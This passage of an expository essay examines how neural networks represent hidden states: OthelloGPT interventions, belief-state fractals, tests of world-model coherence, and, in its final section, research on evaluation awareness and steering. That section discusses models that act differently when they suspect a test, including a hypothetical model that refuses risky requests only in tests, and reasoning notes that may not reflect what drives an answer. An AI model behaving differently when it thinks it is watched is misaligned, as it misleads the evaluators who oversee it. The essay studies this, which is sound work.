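The opening position shows what a successful intervention should do. White has discs on D4 and E5, black has discs on D5 and E4, and black moves first. Black can play C4, D3, E6 or F5, because each traps a white disc. Suppose we change only the network's activity, so that the probe reads D4 as black. If the network uses this state to work out legal moves, it should stop predicting C4 and D3, which no longer trap anything. It should keep E6 and F5, and add F6, which would now trap the disc on E5 diagonally. No real game can reach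 this position, so the network can't have learned the answer from one.

This test is much stricter than decoding. A random disturbance might stop the network from predicting C4 and D3, but it would rarely also make the network predict F6. When such interventions work, they show that a state inside the network serves the function a board would serve.

Neel Nanda and colleagues reinterpreted the finding in 2023, showing that a linear probe is enough if it looks for "my disc" and "your disc" instead of black and white. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, so a disc that is "mine" on one turn is "yours" on the next. A disc that is "mine" is black on black's turn and white on white's turn, so working out its colour requires knowing both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. No weighted sum of these two facts gives the right colour in all four cases, which is why a linear probe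 for black and white does badly.

So the first result depended partly on how the researchers described the game. The better description is relative to the player, as affordances are, which might please an ecological psychologist. But it still describes discs, which the network has to compute from the list of moves because its input never shows them.

Later findings are less clear-cut. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the search to several other language models with new probing methods. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) summarises the debate over OthelloGPT. Some researchers hold that the states found by linear probes have a causal role in the network's behaviour, while others have shown that its model of the board is fragmented. Both can be right, because a network could work out each square using separate rules of thumb,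 some of which fail in unusual games, and still use the results to choose its moves.

### A triangle of beliefs

In Othello, the moves so far determine the board exactly. Often, though, the past leaves us uncertain about the present, and the best a predictor can do is track probabilities. Suppose a pitcher is either fresh or tired, but batters can't see which. He throws 80 per cent fastballs when fresh and 40 per cent when tired, and the rest are change-ups. After each pitch, a fresh pitcher has a 10 per cent chance of becoming tired, and once tired, he stays tired.

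Say a batter thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the pitcher is tired, and then sees a change-up. A tired pitcher throws a change-up 60 per cent of the time and a fresh one 20 per cent, so the new probability that he is tired is

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 0.43

The pitcher may also have become tired since, which raises the probability to about 0.49. A second change-up would raise it to 0.77, while a fastball would lower it to 0.39. Each pitch changes the probability by a fixed rule, and the batter needs to remember only the latest probability. This procedure is called *belief updating*, although a machine can do it without having beliefs in any ordinary sense.

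With two hidden conditions, one number describes the belief, so we can plot it as a point on a line. With three, the belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, and we can plot it as a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one condition, and the centre means all three are equally likely.

If the process can produce three symbols, each symbol moves every point in the triangle to a new place, typically squeezing the whole triangle into a smaller region. The three possible symbols give three such regions, and a second symbol turns those into nine. After ten symbols there are 59,049 possible sequences, and the corresponding beliefs often form a fractal, a pattern whose parts resemble the whole.

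In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Adam Shai and colleagues tested whether this pattern appears inside a network. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to predict symbols from a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states. The network received only the symbols. The experimenters used the theory to calculate which belief an ideal predictor would have after each sequence, so they knew which fractal to look for.

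The researchers recorded the network's activity at every position in every input, concentrating on the *residual stream*, the running total that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. They then looked for a two-dimensional projection of this activity in which each point lay at its theoretical position, and found one that closely resembled the predicted fractal. The match was also associated with better predictions by the network.

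This is more impressive than reading a single variable, because the experimenters had derived a complicated shape in advance. Shai and colleagues suggest that this geometry is fundamental to how transformers build predictions. But their flat view is a linear probe, fitted to the answers the theory gave. It shows that the network's activity is arranged in an orderly way, and interventions would be needed to show that the network uses this arrangement to make predictions.

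The network's task also explains part of the result. When there are three hidden states and three symbols, the probabilities of the next symbol are weighted sums of the beliefs. If different beliefs always give different probabilities, the probabilities determine the belief. The network has to output these probabilities, so its last layer must contain information about the belief in some form, though a linear probe may not be able to read it.

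A harder test would use a process in which two beliefs give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. The pitcher who repeats fastball, fastball, change-up is a simple example. The next pitch is certain to be a fastball both after a change-up and after the first fastball, but the pitch after that differs. A batter has to keep the two situations apart to predict that later pitch. Because a transformer can look back at the list of pitches later, it is doing more than its next prediction requires if it already separates the two situations.

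### Good predictions without the right map

A network can make good predictions without having a coherent picture of what it predicts. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested for this in settings with a limited number of underlying states, where each event leads from one state to exactly one other.

If we ignore hits and foul balls, a baseball at-bat ends with the fourth ball (a bad pitch) or the third strike (a good one). A ball followed by a strike leaves the same count of balls and strikes as a strike followed by a ball, so exactly the same things can happen afterwards. Two balls and three balls leave different counts, but the next pitch can be a ball or a strike in either case. The counts differ only in what can happen after that pitch. After two balls, the same batter can get a ball and then a strike, whereas after three,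 another ball ends his turn.

A network could predict only possible next events and still fail to distinguish two different states, because both states may allow the same next events. Vafa and colleagues therefore based their tests on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result in the theory of formal languages that defines states by everything that can follow them. Causal states extend this definition to probabilities. A network with a coherent model should allow the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state, and different sets of continuations after two that lead to different states.

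Networks trained on games, logic puzzles and navigation did well on existing tests, but new tests showed that their models of the world were far less coherent than they had seemed. A network with an incoherent model can fail when given a slightly different task.

A weakness of these tests is that their results can depend on the researcher's choice of cut-off. A network gives every possible next move some probability, and it counts as allowing a move only if that probability is above the cut-off. A network that gives an illegal move a probability of 0.8 per cent therefore passes with a cut-off of 1 per cent but fails with one of 0.5 per cent. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* proposes a method that does not depend on such a sensitive cut-off. It uses adversarial sequences, which are designed to make the network err. It also warns that probes can make a network's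 model of the world look sounder than it is.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the paths of planets, and it learned to predict them very accurately. They then used an *inductive bias probe*, in which they gave the network a small amount of information about a new task and observed how it extrapolated, rather than reading its activity. If the network had learned Newton's mechanics, its extrapolations should have tended towards Newton's law of gravitation, under which doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force between them to a quarter. But when the researchers searched for the formula that best described the forces it predicted, they got a nonsensical law.

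An invented rule shows how one can predict a path well without knowing anything about forces:

next position = 3 × latest position − 3 × the one before + the one before that

On a circular orbit, with positions recorded one degree apart, the rule's prediction is off by about five millionths of the orbit's radius. For an orbit the size of the Earth's, that is about 800 kilometres in a journey of 2.6 million. The rule contains no terms for the sun, mass or gravity, so it gives no useful information about the force on a planet. It works nearly as well for any other smooth path.

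The network probably did something more complicated, but the rule shows why accurate prediction is weak evidence of a particular model. The rule also resembles the strategy of a fielder who runs so as to cancel the ball's optical acceleration. Nobody thinks his skill is defective just because he can't calculate the force of gravity on the ball. An ecological psychologist could say that the network had become attuned to useful patterns in the paths.

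A cognitive psychologist can reply that the network might have a model of something else. Vafa and his co-authors considered this possibility and looked for other patterns towards which the networks were biased. They also found that networks with a better inductive bias were better at learning new tasks that depended on the same underlying model. Engineers therefore have a reason to care about the difference between the two kinds of success, whatever they think about representation.

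### The transcript as a scoreboard

Ecological psychologists point out that the surroundings can carry the effects of the past, and language models are an unusually clear example. A language model writes text in *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. It chooses each token by processing all the text so far, including the tokens it has already written. Most models save some of their earlier calculations to avoid repeating them, but they could recalculate all of them from the text.

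The transcript therefore records the past as a scoreboard does. Two copies of the same model given the same transcript assign the same odds to the next token, whatever else either has done that day. The two batters who saw the same fastballs differed because only one had heard the coach's tip, but a tip can affect the model's odds only if it is in the transcript or if training on it has changed the model.

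A model that can read a transcript still needs internal states. Training leaves lasting changes in its connections, which determine how it responds to the transcript. The transcript also records only events, not what follows from them. A baseball scoreboard shows the current count of balls and strikes, but a list of 30 Othello moves doesn't show the current board. OthelloGPT doesn't have to remember the moves, because the transcript records them, but it does have to work out the board from them, and the result exists only in its activity.

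Researchers can look for an expectancy in two places in this arrangement, and editing each teaches them something different. Suppose a network has learned to predict the pitcher who throws a change-up after 60 per cent of his fastballs and never throws two change-ups in a row. The transcript ends with a fastball, so the network gives a change-up a probability of 60 per cent.

If we change the last entry to a change-up, that probability should fall to almost zero. This would show that the network's prediction depends on the last pitch, without our assuming anything about the network's insides. But the experiment tests only behaviour, and Lee's switch and Ned's table of odds would respond the same way.

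Suppose we instead leave the transcript unchanged and alter the activity that a probe reads as "the last pitch was a fastball". If the probability of a change-up again falls to almost zero, we have located a state through which the earlier pitch has its effect. If the probability does not fall, we learn less, because a later layer can still use the original entry to restore the information we removed.

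Editing a model's internal activity can also have effects that outlast the edit. If the edit leads the model to write "he never throws two in a row", that sentence becomes part of the transcript and affects what the model writes afterwards. Researchers can test for this by removing the edit but leaving the sentence, and then removing the sentence as well. If the effect persists after the first step but disappears after the second, the sentence in the transcript was sustaining it.

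Many recent language models write a long passage of reasoning before they answer, so they often produce sentences of this kind. These notes can work like the card on which a batter writes the coach's tip. They are also uncertain evidence about what the model is doing, because a model may write something that has no influence on its answer or leave out something that does.

### Whether a model expects to be tested

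Researchers worry that language models may behave differently during tests. If a model acts more cautiously in a test than in ordinary use, the test is misleading. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from ordinary use *evaluation awareness*, a name that suggests an inner state, although they first observe only a difference in behaviour.

Such a difference has several possible explanations. Test questions often look artificial. They may be unusually tidy, or present a temptation that rarely comes up in real life. A model could learn to respond cautiously to these features without any internal representation of tests, just as a batter could learn to respond to the height of Tyler Glasnow's glove without knowing why it moved.

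Recognising a test also differs from expecting one's answers to be graded. A model may classify the current question as test-like, but an expectancy concerns a future event, such as a researcher reading and scoring the answer. Two changes to the transcript would help distinguish these possibilities, assuming that the model normally treats its contents as true.

| Transcript | Model that responds to the look of a test | Model that expects grading |
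|---|---|---|
| Test-like question, with a note that nobody will grade the answer | Acts as in a test | Acts as in ordinary use |
| Ordinary question, with a note that researchers will grade the answer | Acts as in ordinary use | Acts as in a test |

The comparison resembles outcome devaluation because it changes only the supposed outcome. Its obvious weakness is that a note about grading may itself be a feature the model has learned to associate with tests. Varying the wording would help, especially if some notes conveyed the same thing without the usual vocabulary.

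A model's stated reasoning is another kind of evidence. Some models write that they may be in a test, which researchers call *verbalised* evaluation awareness. This is more specific than a change in behaviour because it mentions the test. But a model trained on many discussions of AI testing might write such a sentence whenever a question resembles those discussions, without the sentence affecting what it does. A model might also respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

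*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares what models write with their internal activity. The researchers looked for a direction in a model's activity that separates test-like inputs from others, and measured how well such directions work with a score called AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen test-like input scores higher along the direction than a randomly chosen ordinary input, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

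Internal activity and verbalisation do not necessarily go together, so the researchers asked whether one could cause the other. They used *steering*, in which the experimenter adds a multiple of the chosen direction to the activity of one layer while the model is writing. In simplified form,

new activity = old activity + α × direction

where α sets the size of the push and its sign determines which way it goes. Here, negative values pushed the activity towards the test-like side. A judge scored how far each response expressed awareness of being tested, and the researchers compared the average score with and without steering.

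The researchers tested four models, along with versions saved at different stages of training. In three of them, Olmo3-7B Think, Olmo3-32B Think and Qwen3-8B, pushing the activity towards the test-like side made the models express more awareness of being tested, as predicted. The size of the effect varied by model. Very large pushes could also damage a model's general performance, which makes results at those strengths hard to interpret.

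Steering shows that the activity the probe reads can influence what the model writes about tests, which neither the probe nor the written reasoning could show. Li and colleagues took the same step with Othello.

The prediction is much less specific than it was in Othello, where changing one disc should remove two particular moves and add a particular third. Pushing activity in a test-like direction should produce more talk about tests, but it would also do that if the direction stood for the topic of testing in general. A person who has just read an article about hidden cameras may mention them more often without expecting to be filmed. To exclude this explanation, an experimenter could steer a model while it discusses somebody else's exam. If the direction concerns the model's own situation, steering should affect what the model writes about that situation more than what it writes about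 the exam.

The experiment also measured talk about tests rather than the change in conduct that first worried researchers. Suppose a model refuses a risky request in a test but complies in ordinary use. If it refuses because it expects to be tested, steering it towards the test-like side during ordinary use should make it refuse, and steering it the other way during a test should make it comply. The experimenter would also need to steer the model equally hard in random directions, in case any disturbance makes it more cautious. If the model refuses only after writing that it is being tested, deleting that sentence would show whether the refusal came from the sentence or from the activity behind it.

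*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also offers some evidence about where the state comes from. In models that had only learned to predict text, the layers that responded most to steering were scattered, with no clear peak. After *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns from examples of good responses, the effect was limited to fewer layers, which stayed much the same through later training. The researchers conclude that this stage is central to shaping how models represent evaluation.

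This kind of learning history matters to philosophers who think a state's past successes help determine what it represents. If training rewarded a response because it suited tests, a state that produces the response could have the function of indicating a test, and it would then be wrong when it occurred in ordinary use. If training only rewarded caution about tidy, tempting questions, the same state would be accurate whenever such a question appeared, whether or not anyone was testing the model. To decide between these descriptions, researchers would need to know which examples the model learned from and what distinguished the ones that shaped its response, because recording the state more precisely would not settle the question.
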